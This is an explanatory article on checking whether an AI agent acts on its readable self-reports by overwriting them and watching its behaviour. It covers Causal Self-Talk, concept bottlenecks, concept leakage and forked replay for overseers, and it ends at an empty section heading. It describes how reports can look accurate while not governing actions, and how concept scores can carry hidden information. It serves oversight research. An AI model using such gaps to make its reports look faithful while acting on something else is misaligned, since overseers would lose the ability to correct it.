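# Testing whether an AI agent acts on what it reports by changing the report

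## What does it mean to test whether an agent is committed to a value it reports?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually over many steps. Between steps it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that holds what it has retained from earlier observations. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so researchers sometimes build the agent to also output a short, readable report about something in its internal state, such as where an object is. An overseer, the person or system supervising the agent, would like to rely on that report. One way to test whether the agent acts on what it reports is to change the report while the agent runs and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

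For example, an agent might have to fetch an object from one of four rooms (red, blue, green or yellow). It reports "the object is in the red room" and heads there. Its reported value is "red", where "value" means the setting of a variable, not necessarily a moral value. Here the variable is a belief about the world, but it could also be a confidence (80% sure of red) or a goal (fetch the object first, recharge later).

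An agent is committed to a value it reports to the degree that its action depends on that value. Commitment in this sense doesn't involve a promise. The overseer measures it with an intervention, which means changing the reported value from outside, holding everything else fixed, and observing what changes as a result. Suppose the overseer overwrites "red" with "blue". If the agent then walks to the blue room, its action depended on the report, but if it still walks to the red room, something other than the report determined where it went.

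### Two definitions of faithfulness

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) proposed this check for agents that learn by trial and error. At time t, the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds an internal state mₜ. An update rule f computes the next state from the current state and the next observation: mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ). The policy, the rule that selects actions, depends on the state: πₜ = h(mₜ). A trained decoder translates mₜ into a readable report zₜ, which is "red" in the four-room example.

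They then define two properties. **Correlational faithfulness** is how consistent behaviour is with z when the decoder reports z and nobody intervenes. **Causal faithfulness** is how consistent behaviour becomes with a new value z', rather than with z, when someone changes the report from z to z'.

One experiment used a simulated building with a central room and four outer ones. Each outer room held a duck with a made-up label, and an instruction told the agent which label to find. To measure correlational faithfulness, the researchers checked how much probability the agent's report, made in the central room, assigned to the room it visited next. The score did not depend on whether the right duck was in that room. To measure causal faithfulness, they injected a message giving a randomly chosen outer room as the duck's location, then counted how often the agent went there next. Since the choice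 of room was random, an agent that ignored the message would still go to the named room about one time in four.

Roy and colleagues consider causal faithfulness the much stronger property because it lets an overseer check whether the agent is committed to a value while the agent is running. They say this check is "especially useful when out of distribution", meaning in conditions that differ from training. Their experiments did not test that claim, and their discussion of limitations leaves open how well the method would work in such conditions.

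In these equations, neither f nor h takes the report zₜ as an input, so an ordinary decoder must fail the check. Overwriting the report cannot affect the agent's next action, however accurate the report was. Feeding the report back in, so that mₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ), opens a path from report to action. But training does little to make the network use that path, because mₜ already contains nearly everything that zₜ could add. Agents with this change scored only slightly above chance on causal faithfulness, and Roy and colleagues devised a training method, Causal Self-Talk, to make the agent's actions depend on its reports.

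### Two agents with the same record

An invented example shows how widely the two properties can diverge. An overseer watches agents A and B for 100 trials each without intervening. Each agent goes to the room it reported on 95 of its trials, so the two are equal in correlational faithfulness.

The overseer now runs another 100 trials with each agent, each time replacing the reported room with one of the other three, picked at random. A goes to the new room 90 times, and B goes there only 3 times.

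Some of those visits would have happened without the edit. In the unedited trials, each agent went to a room other than the one it reported 5 times in 100. If those visits were spread evenly over the three other rooms, each room would get one or two. B's 3 visits are therefore about what we would expect if the edit had no effect, while A's 90 are about 88 more than expected. In A's remaining ten trials, something besides the report determined where it went, so its commitment is high but incomplete.

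B's reports can be accurate even though B doesn't act on them, because the reports and the actions have a common source. B's internal state records that the object is in the red room. The policy uses that state to head for red, and the decoder uses the same state to output "red". Similarly, a car's speedometer tracks the speed closely, but pushing the needle to 90 with a finger doesn't make the car go faster. The cruise control may display the same number, but raising that setting makes the car accelerate.

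The check shows that B does not act on its report of the record in its internal state, so the overseer has been editing a copy. It does not show that B has no belief about the object or that it acts on some other belief, because B may act entirely on the record itself. This finding is narrower than the everyday sense of "not committed" suggests.

### Information present and information used

Roy and colleagues explain the weakness of decoders with a distinction from research on language. A decoder shows that information is present in the internal state, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers in that field trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from a network's internal activity. For some years, many took a probe's success as a sign that the network relied on the property.

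Two papers from 2020 undercut the inference. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. In one network design, a probe could still tell past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with.

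In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed from BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, whatever a linear probe could use to identify a given property, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same amount of random information cut it to 56%. A probe could also detect where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction at 94% when BERT saw the whole sentence. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that with the original erasing technique, random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones in two of three cases, a problem that disappeared with more precise methods. The figures for particular properties therefore call for some caution, but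 the distinction between information a probe can detect and information the model uses has held up well.

The robots in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) come closest to the four-room case. Jiang, Cao and colleagues studied programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Probes recovered the newly named object from the internal activity with high accuracy. Yet across four such programs in simulation, the robot went for the new object in only 0.5% to 13% of trials and for the old one in 86.5% to 98.3%. This was not a run of Roy and colleagues' check, because the experimenters changed an instruction, which is an input, rather than a report. It does show that an overseer with a good decoder could read off the right target and still see the robot pick up the wrong object.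 Language models can show a similar gap. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe could recover the right answer from a model's last layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model answered wrongly.

Whether a network appears to use a piece of information can also depend on where in the network one intervenes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the internal activity, but erasing what they read had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the network's link back to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1 point. Interventions elsewhere in the network indicated that depth helps to compute the link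 to the matching bracket, so the null result from erasing depth ruled out only one route by which the network might use it.

A poor probe score is also no evidence that a model isn't using the information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes were poor at recovering the total from the image patches that contained objects, yet transplanting the activity of one such patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. In the last layers, probes recovered the total very well from those patches, but transplanting their activity did not change the answer.

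Sometimes an edit fails because of a flaw in the probe, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how. When a network's internal activity is split into independent directions, a standard linear probe gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and a penalty term, λ/n. Here n is the number of samples and λ is a number the researcher chooses. If λ is zero, a direction that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight because of a tiny, accidental covariance. In a small test network, the probe without a penalty decoded the target about forty times more accurately than one with a well-chosen penalty. But edits along the penalised probe's directions brought the network's output about a hundred times closer to the correct one. The network did use the variable, but the more accurate probe had picked out the wrong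 part of the activity.

Information decoded from a network can also affect what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded plans from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. By altering the plans inside the network, they could steer the agent into carrying out different ones. Their claim that the agent acts on its plans rests on this intervention.

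### Three questions about a report

Someone who calls a report "faithful" may mean that it is true, that it matches the agent's internal state, or that the agent's action depends on it. Replacing the report and watching the behaviour tests only whether the action depends on the report.

Truth and match come apart whenever the agent is honestly wrong, so to speak. Suppose somebody moves the object from the red room to the blue one while the agent is elsewhere. The report "red" is now false, though it matches the internal record perfectly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, relies on this separation. Its procedure asks a model about a proposition three times in neutral terms, adds two related questions, and treats the answers as a belief only if they agree. Without such a belief to contradict, a false statement does not count as a lie. (The benchmark infers the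 belief from further answers, so it gets at the internal state only indirectly.)

Match and dependence are easier to confuse, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model to choose products for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, then asked it to state those preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. They call this agreement between report and choice "faithfulness", and treat "grounding", whether the report arises from the process it describes, as a separate question. Causal faithfulness in Roy and colleagues' sense is different again, because it concerns how the report affects the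 action. Agent B's reports could be perfectly grounded, like the speedometer's, and B would still fail the check.

An agent can also act on a report that is false, and the check itself creates this case. When the overseer replaces "red" with "blue" in agent A's report and A walks to the blue room, A passes by acting on a false report that contradicts whatever the rest of its memory holds about the object. Passing therefore doesn't show whether A's reports are usually right.

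Whether an agent's actions depend on its report may not matter if the report predicts them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a language model's explanation describes its reasoning, regardless of whether the explanation played any causal part in the answer. Across 18 models, reading the explanations helped other models predict what the explainer would do on related inputs, and removed up to a third of their errors. Mayne and colleagues expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning before they write anything, so that explanations which play no causal part will become the norm. For prediction in familiar conditions, dependence does seem unnecessary. The overseer can use B's report to predict where B will go 95 times in 100, even though B failed the check. But if the overseer spots an error in B's report and corrects it, B will still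 go to the wrong room.

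## How can an agent be built so that its report drives its actions?

An agent acts on its report only if the report can reach the policy and training has made the network use it. Roy and colleagues found that feeding the report back as an input meets only the first condition, because the memory already holds nearly all the information in the report. The report may even be a less accurate copy of that information, since the agent samples it from the decoder's probabilities.

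Researchers can get around this either by making the memory unreliable during training, so that the agent has to rely on the report, or by giving the policy access only to the readable values.

### Causal Self-Talk

Roy and colleagues, who presented Causal Self-Talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, make the memory unreliable. At step t the decoder produces the report zₜ from the current memory mₜ, as usual. The training procedure then swaps mₜ for mₛ, the memory that the agent held at some earlier step s of the same episode. It computes the next state from the old memory, the current report and the next observation:

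m̃ₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₛ), where s < t

The tilde marks the state that results from the swap, and the policy selects its next action from that state.

Suppose the agent in the four-room example looked into the red room at step 30, saw the object there and walked back to the middle room. At step 40, its memory holds the object's location and its report is "red". The procedure then restores the memory from step 10, before the agent had looked anywhere, and the next observation shows only the middle room. The location is now only in the report, which works like a message from the agent to an earlier version of itself. The agent can walk straight to the object if it uses the report, but otherwise it has to search again.

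The swap doesn't keep this message readable, because the agent could pass on the location in a private code that the update rule f learned to use. A separate part of the training ties the message to its meaning by teaching the decoder with labelled data, in this case the true locations from the simulator.

### Three training objectives

Restoring an old memory makes the message useful but doesn't determine what the agent should do with it. Roy and colleagues tried three objectives.

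CST-RL (RL stands for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward) swaps the agent's memory while it is acting and lets it continue from there. The agent is still trained to collect as much reward as possible, and the message now helps it do that. In the experiments, each step had a 3% chance of a swap, or about 150 swaps in an episode of 5,000 steps. This method needs extra data because the agent has to gather new experience with a damaged memory.

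CST-MR (memory reconstruction) works on recordings of past episodes. From the old memory and the message, the network has to reproduce the memory that the agent really had at the next step. The penalty is the squared distance between the two:

L_MR = ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖²

That is a lot for a short message to contain. The memory in these agents was a network with 512 units, which can hold much that is unrelated to an object's location.

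CST-PD (policy distillation, which means training one policy to imitate another) also uses recordings, but it compares actions instead of memories:

L_PD = Σₖ γ(k) · KL(πₜ₊ₖ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ₖ)

Here πₜ₊ₖ is the agent's actual policy k steps later, and π̃ₜ₊ₖ is the policy it would have had after the swap. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The factor γ(k) sets how much each later step counts. Roy and colleagues gave every step the same weight up to a randomly chosen cut-off. A difference between the two memories adds nothing to the total unless it changes what the agent does.

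CST-RL and CST-PD can train different behavior when the agent has bad habits. For example, an agent may have seen the object in the red room but always look into the blue room first. CST-PD trains the version with the old memory to look into the blue room first too, because its aim is imitation. CST-RL trains that version to go straight to the red room, because that earns more reward. Roy and colleagues say that CST-PD therefore targets faithfulness by design, whereas CST-RL's success may depend on a task where a faithful message also earns the most reward.

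All three objectives make the report a cause of what the agent does next. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead trains a model to describe the causes of its behaviour accurately. Its method inserts text into a prompt, then records whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the inserted text. The model is rewarded when both happen or neither does. This should make its explanations more accurate about what influenced the decision, but nothing in the reward makes the decision depend on the explanation, so an overseer who edited the explanation would have no reason to expect a different decision.

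### The DaxDucks experiment

Roy and colleagues tested Causal Self-Talk in a task called DaxDucks, set in the five-room building described earlier. The agent sees through a simulated camera and receives text. It starts each trial in the middle room, facing a random direction, and receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." The four ducks in the outer rooms look identical, but each has one of four tags (dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork). To read a tag, the agent has to enter the room and look at the duck.

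Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward. The agent then starts again from the middle with a new instruction. Between trials, the simulator shuffles the ducks' tags with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The agent therefore does best if it remembers where each tag is and updates that memory when it finds a duck with an unexpected tag.

The reports took one of two forms. A one-hot report gave a room for each of the four tags, with each room encoded as a row of zeros with a single one. A language report was a sentence about the instructed tag only, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." In both cases, the decoder learned from the true locations. It couldn't determine the tags of ducks that the agent hadn't looked at, so its best prediction for those tags was to spread probability over the remaining rooms.

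Roy and colleagues compared the three versions of Causal Self-Talk with an ordinary decoder and with a re-routed decoder, which feeds the report back as an input but never swaps the memory. They scored all five on causal faithfulness by injecting, at the start of each trial, a message that named a random outer room.

An agent that ignores the message scores 25% on this test, however well it knows the building. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities that it goes to each of the four rooms. The injected message names each room with probability ¼, regardless of what the agent was going to do, so the chance of a match is ¼p₁ + ¼p₂ + ¼p₃ + ¼p₄, which equals ¼ because the four probabilities add up to 1. This is true both for an agent that guesses and for one that always heads for the right duck. A score of 25% therefore means that the message had no effect, and 100% means that it determined where the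 agent went every time.

With one-hot reports, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk scored well above the two decoders. Roy and colleagues describe the re-routed decoder's result as "no measurable progress" in one place and as a small increase above chance in another. When nobody edited the messages, the agents' reports matched their behaviour about equally well regardless of training method, so only an intervention could distinguish them, as with agents A and B.

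The variants differed more when the reports were in language. CST-RL still gave the message a strong influence and CST-PD a moderate one. CST-MR mostly failed, either interfering with learning the task or leaving the message without influence. Results were weaker overall than with one-hot messages, perhaps because a sentence covers only one tag and a one-hot message covers all four. The averages come from one to ten training runs per method, so the ranking of the variants is less certain than the gap between Causal Self-Talk and the decoders.

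### Steering with true messages

Most messages in the random-room test are false, because the named room holds the right duck only one time in four. Roy and colleagues therefore ran a second test, of what they call semantic control, to see whether true messages would help the agent earn more.

Roy and colleagues first measured the reward at two extremes. In one, the simulator shuffled the tags on every trial, so the agent's memory of the previous trial was no use and it had to search. In the other, the simulator never shuffled them, so the agent could learn the layout once and rely on it. The researchers then shuffled the tags on every trial again, but injected a message with the correct locations at the start of each one. A one-hot message gave the locations of all four tags, and a sentence gave only the location of the tag in the instruction. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use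 this information to earn reward, and those trained with CST-RL did so most effectively. An overseer can therefore use the same channel to read the agent's reports and to direct the agent.

Both tests share an important limitation. Causal Self-Talk can in theory restore any earlier memory, but in these experiments it always restored the one from the start of the episode, when the agent knew nothing about the ducks. Because they had trained the agents this way, Roy and colleagues also had to reset the memory to that starting point whenever they injected a message. Each intervention therefore changed both the message and the memory, so a high score doesn't show that the message would override a memory that contradicts it.

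The reset also means that the report has to include everything relevant to behaviour. That is easy enough in DaxDucks, where the agent can see which room it is in and needs little besides the locations of the tags. A delivery robot that has dropped off two of its five parcels would need more. If someone corrected its report of where the third parcel should go, and the correction wiped its memory, the robot would have no record of which parcels it had delivered unless the report included that too. Roy and colleagues call the requirement unrealistic for more complex environments, where the agent would have to combine an injected value with its existing memory. They suggest that training with memories from later in the episode could teach it to do so, but they did not try this.

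### Concept bottlenecks

The second design doesn't need to damage the memory, because the policy never sees it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that classify images in two stages. One part, g, turns the image x into scores for a list of human-readable concepts, and a second part, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues contrast this with two looser arrangements. In the first, a network predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the same image, so editing a concept leaves the answer unchanged, as with the ordinary decoder. In the second, the network predicts the answer from the concepts and the image together. Editing a concept may then have some effect, but the image still reaches the answer through a side channel, where the network may be working out the same concept. An agent trained with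 Causal Self-Talk has a side channel of this sort in its memory, which the reset in DaxDucks emptied before each edit.

In one task, the network graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with a radiologist's readings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. In the other task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, an ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, while the bottleneck versions misidentified 19.9% to 24.3%.

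Forcing every answer through the concepts does not ensure that the network responds sensibly to an edit. Koh and colleagues compared different ways of training the two parts. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where the researcher chooses λ. With λ at 0.01 in the x-ray task, supplying the true concepts made the answers slightly worse. Such a small λ put little pressure on the scores to match the concepts they were named after, so f had learned to use scores that meant something else. Training f separately, on true concept values, made the network respond better to edits but slightly less accurate when nobody intervened.

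In the jointly trained version of the bird classifiers, f receives raw scores with no fixed range, so anyone changing "black wings" from no to yes has to decide how large a score to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for yes and the 5th for no. When they rebuilt the network to pass on probabilities between 0 and 1, edits worked better, but the error rate without edits rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

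Reported values also depend on one another, and a plain bottleneck doesn't model this dependence. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out that correcting "white wing" leaves the score for "white belly" unchanged, although birds with one often have the other. On the bird task, a standard model needed an average of 13 corrections per image to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy. They added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction, which in some cases cut the number of corrections needed by more than 70%.

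Such a network helps an overseer who is testing commitment by keeping an edited report consistent. Without it, one concept in the report could place the object in the blue room while another places it in the red room. But the network also makes one edit change several reported values, so the overseer can't attribute the new behaviour to a single one of them.

### Agents with bottlenecks

For an agent, the bottleneck goes inside the policy, so that the action depends on the situation only through the concepts. In the four-room example, the concepts would have to include the object's location and also the agent's own location, the direction it is facing and whether there is a wall ahead, because the policy needs these inputs to walk anywhere. The agent could still have a memory, as long as g reads it and f does not.

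All of these concepts need labels during training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the number of labels. It alternates between training the concept predictor and training the policy, so that the labelled examples come from situations the agent meets as it improves. It requests labels for situations where several copies of the predictor give different outputs, and skips many steps at random to avoid labelling near-duplicates. It needed at most 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in the video game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method earned about the same reward using between 1 and 15 million labels.

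Ye and colleagues then tested whether the policy responded to its concepts. When they corrupted the concept values, for instance by changing each one at random with probability 0.2, the reward fell sharply. The reward recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In a small grid world with a key and a door, altering only the concept that records whether the door is open changed the agent's next action.

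*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) examines which concepts to include. It defines a concept as decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that require different actions. Its smallest example has four positions in a loop, numbered 1 to 4, with a reward for being at 1 or 3. An agent that knows only whether its position is even can stay put on odd numbers and move on even ones, and it earns 9.5. An agent that knows only whether its position is divisible by 3 earns 9.1, because it can't tell position 1, where it should stay, from positions 2 and 4, where it should move.

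To measure such confusion in larger tasks, Raman and colleagues compare the future reward the agent can expect from each action in two situations. The distance between the situations is the largest difference for any one action. Let ε be the greatest distance between any two situations that have the same concept values, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. The loss from seeing only the concepts is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Their algorithm picks a limited number of concepts to keep these distances small.

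They tested the selected concepts on policies they had stopped training early, correcting a random half of the concept values while the agent ran. Rewards were 87% higher than with the best competing selection in a grid world and 40% higher in a pole-balancing task, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing. Some of this lead existed before any corrections, so not all of it comes from a better response to them.

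Decision relevance also matters when interpreting a failed check. If two values of a concept call for the same action, swapping them should not change the agent's behaviour, even if the agent depends completely on its concepts. An overseer learns something from unchanged behaviour only when the new value calls for a different action.

### A changed action and the implied action

A policy for the board game Go illustrates a separate problem, how to count a success. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an agent on a 7×7 board, froze the part that processes the position, and sorted its output into 64 clusters. A new policy then learned to play from only the number of the current cluster. Pravetz calls these clusters concepts, although they have no human-readable labels.

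Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the cluster in each with five alternatives, one at a time. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 overrides. In the median position, four of the five alternatives changed it. He suggests that some positions leave so few moves open that the cluster matters little.

The 69.4% is weaker evidence of commitment than it may seem. The policy receives only the cluster number, so its moves had to depend on that number, and the figure mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. It also counts any change of action as a success. Go on this board has 50 possible actions (49 points and a pass), so an edit that made the policy pick one at random would change the action 98% of the time if all 50 were legal.

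A changed action is weaker evidence than the specific action that the new concept implies. DaxDucks checks for the implied action. For example, a message that places the gavagai in the blue room implies a visit to the blue room. An agent that went to a random outer room after every edit would score only 25%. Nobody could apply this standard to Prism's clusters, since "cluster 16" doesn't imply any move that an observer could name in advance. The corrections by Ye and colleagues give intermediate evidence. Restoring a true concept raised the reward, so the changes in behaviour tended to be the right ones, but reward over a whole game doesn't show whether each action matched its concept.

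Pravetz also measured how much each cluster mattered for winning, by playing random legal moves whenever that cluster came up. Cluster 16 came up in 15.4% of positions, and random play there cut the share of games won from 100% to 51.8%. Random play in the most common cluster, which came up in 33.0% of positions, lowered the share by only 9.4 percentage points. An overseer with time for only a few interventions could easily use them on a value that comes up often but hardly affects the outcome.

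Another agent in the study won 98% of its games even though its board processing put every position it encountered into a single cluster. It had learned one way of playing that beat this opponent regardless of the position. So good performance with a bottleneck is no evidence that the concepts carry information about the situation.

The same method failed in the video game Breakout, where the main agent's average reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, about the same as random play. The clusters came from still frames, which don't show which way the ball is moving. As with the reset in DaxDucks, the policy can't use information that the readable values leave out.

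### How concept scores leak

A concept score can encode information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose the four-room agent has a concept "object in the red room", scored from 0 to 1. Training might lead the concept predictor to output 0.91 when the battery is low and 0.94 when it is full, and the policy to recharge first whenever it receives 0.91. An overseer would read both scores as yes. If the overseer then set the score to 1, the agent might skip recharging, a change in behaviour unrelated to the object.

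Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept ĉ leaks information about the answer y if it reveals more about y than the true concept c does:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

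A predicted concept can leak information about other concepts in the same way. In a small demonstration, Parisini and colleagues trained networks on two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if either concept was yes. When they gave little weight to concept accuracy, the score for the first concept became a very strong predictor of both the answer and the second concept.

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model picks up signs of spread, it can store them in the score for tumour grade. When a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

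High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that stores the name of a basketball team inside the concept "young", because the name helps it label people as male. The paper proposes taking the concepts least related to the answer and training two simple classifiers on them, one with the true values and one with the predicted values. If the classifier with the predicted values does much better, the predicted values must contain extra information.

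Other researchers have proposed direct measures of leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that the amount of leakage depended heavily on the number of input features and concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that their two scores, one for leakage about the answer and one for leakage between concepts, predict well how a model's performance changes under intervention.

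A low leakage score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied scores of this kind to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and the worst design scored 0.108. The best scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An overseer who edited those concepts would be in the same position as with agent B.

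The surest protection is to convert each concept to a plain yes or no before the policy receives it, and to train the concept predictor and the policy separately. Parisini and colleagues note that such a model can't leak, because training on the task doesn't change the concept predictor and a yes or no has no decimals that could carry extra information. The model can also do worse at its task, because the policy no longer receives anything the concepts fail to cover. Some designers therefore add a bypass around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that restricting a model to the bottleneck can substantially degrade its performance when the concepts are incomplete, but it also counts the bypass as a direct route for leakage. The one-hot messages in DaxDucks are close to the strict yes-or-no design, since each message names a single room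 per tag, but an agent whose memory is intact still has a route around them.

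## How would an overseer run the check on a working agent?

Roy and colleagues scored causal faithfulness as an average over many trials in a simulator, but someone overseeing a working agent needs to know whether it will act on the report it is giving now. Nobody has established a protocol for checking this. The procedure below combines separately published techniques, most of which researchers developed for other purposes, such as debugging.

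Suppose the four-room agent is in the middle room, reports "red" and is about to set off. The overseer would take these steps:

1. Pause the agent and save the moment, including the agent's memory, the state of its surroundings and the position of any random-number generator.
2. Record the reported value, "red".
3. Write down what each alternative value should make the agent do. Here, "blue" implies that the agent enters the blue room next.
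4. Make forks, which are copies of the agent and its environment that start from the saved moment and can act without real effects.
5. Replace the reported value in some of the forks and let them run.
6. Run control interventions in other forks. These are edits that should leave the behaviour unchanged.
7. Compare what each fork did with the predictions from step 3.
8. Let the original agent proceed with its original report, or hold it back.

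The overseer has to write down the predictions before running the forks, because afterwards they could easily read almost any change in behaviour as the right one. They can also use the predictions to work out how long each fork has to run. If the blue and green rooms lie along the same corridor, the overseer can't tell from the first few steps which room the agent is heading for.

### Experimenting on agents in simulators

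An early statement of this approach comes from Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They put trained agents into small simulated worlds and write each run as a set of equations:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Here w is the state of the world, o the agent's observation, m its memory and a its action. All the randomness in the run comes from the seed ω. With ω fixed, the run is deterministic, so an analyst can rewind to any step, change one thing and run forward again. Any difference between the two runs must come from that change.

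In one experiment, two agents were trained to collect a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. One trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. The other trained on all four combinations. In mazes with the usual pairing, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was there. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. The second agent still went to a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but the first did so with probability 0.536, because it had learned to follow the floor. The researchers changed the maze rather than a report, although Déletang and colleagues note that an analyst could also intervene on an agent's internal state.

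Another of their experiments shows why the overseer has to save the surroundings as well as the agent. An agent without internal memory had to pass a cue at the start of a corridor and turn the correct way at the end. It did this by walking along one wall or the other, so its position recorded the cue, and a saved copy of its network alone would have missed that record. When the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end at most 11% of the time, while an agent with a memory was still almost always right.

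### Making a fork that matches the live run

Agents built on language models often work through other software, so the saved moment may include open files, running programs and half-finished sessions. A snapshot can easily omit something, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. Copies made from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

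The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so all the copies drew the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, the copies matched the live run in every state. The final scores had been identical throughout, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

An overseer can test for such gaps in advance, during harmless work, by making an unedited fork and comparing its next actions with the live agent's. An exact match may be impossible when a company hosts the language model on its own servers, because the same input doesn't always produce the same output there. The overseer then needs many unedited forks to find out how often the agent takes each action.

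If an overseer can't copy the agents' state directly, they may be able to rebuild it. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts the agents from the beginning and supplies the recorded result of each model or tool call instead of making the call again. It stops if a call doesn't match the recording. At the chosen point, it applies the intervention and runs everything after that live.

### Control interventions

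*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes the simplest comparison, which is to restore a snapshot into two branches and change one thing in one of them. One pair is enough if the simulation is deterministic, but a language-model agent may act differently on a second attempt even with no change, so the overseer needs to repeat each branch.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) repeat both the changed and the unchanged branch. Their agents do simulated office work for an online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. After a failed run, another model (the diagnoser) chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restore the state before that step by re-running every recorded action and confirming that each observation comes back identical. They then carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue on its own, five times. They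 do the same with the agent's original action at that step, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's.

This subtraction matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one run, the agent succeeded in all five continuations with a diagnoser's replacement email, compared with one in five with the original. Another diagnoser replaced a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded three times in five with its original refund. Across 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring diagnoser raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

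*ReplayRCA* replaces actions, so its results show whether an action affected the outcome and not whether the agent acts on its reports. The comparison carries over, though. For the four-room agent, the overseer could run three controls:

- Leave some forks unedited.
- Overwrite "red" with "red", using the same mechanism as for the real edits.
- Change the reported location of an object that the agent isn't fetching.

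The second control is particularly important for agents like those in DaxDucks, where every injection came with a memory reset. The control would also include the reset, so if the agent wandered instead of going to the red room, the overseer would know that the reset was disrupting it.

### A worked case with twelve forks

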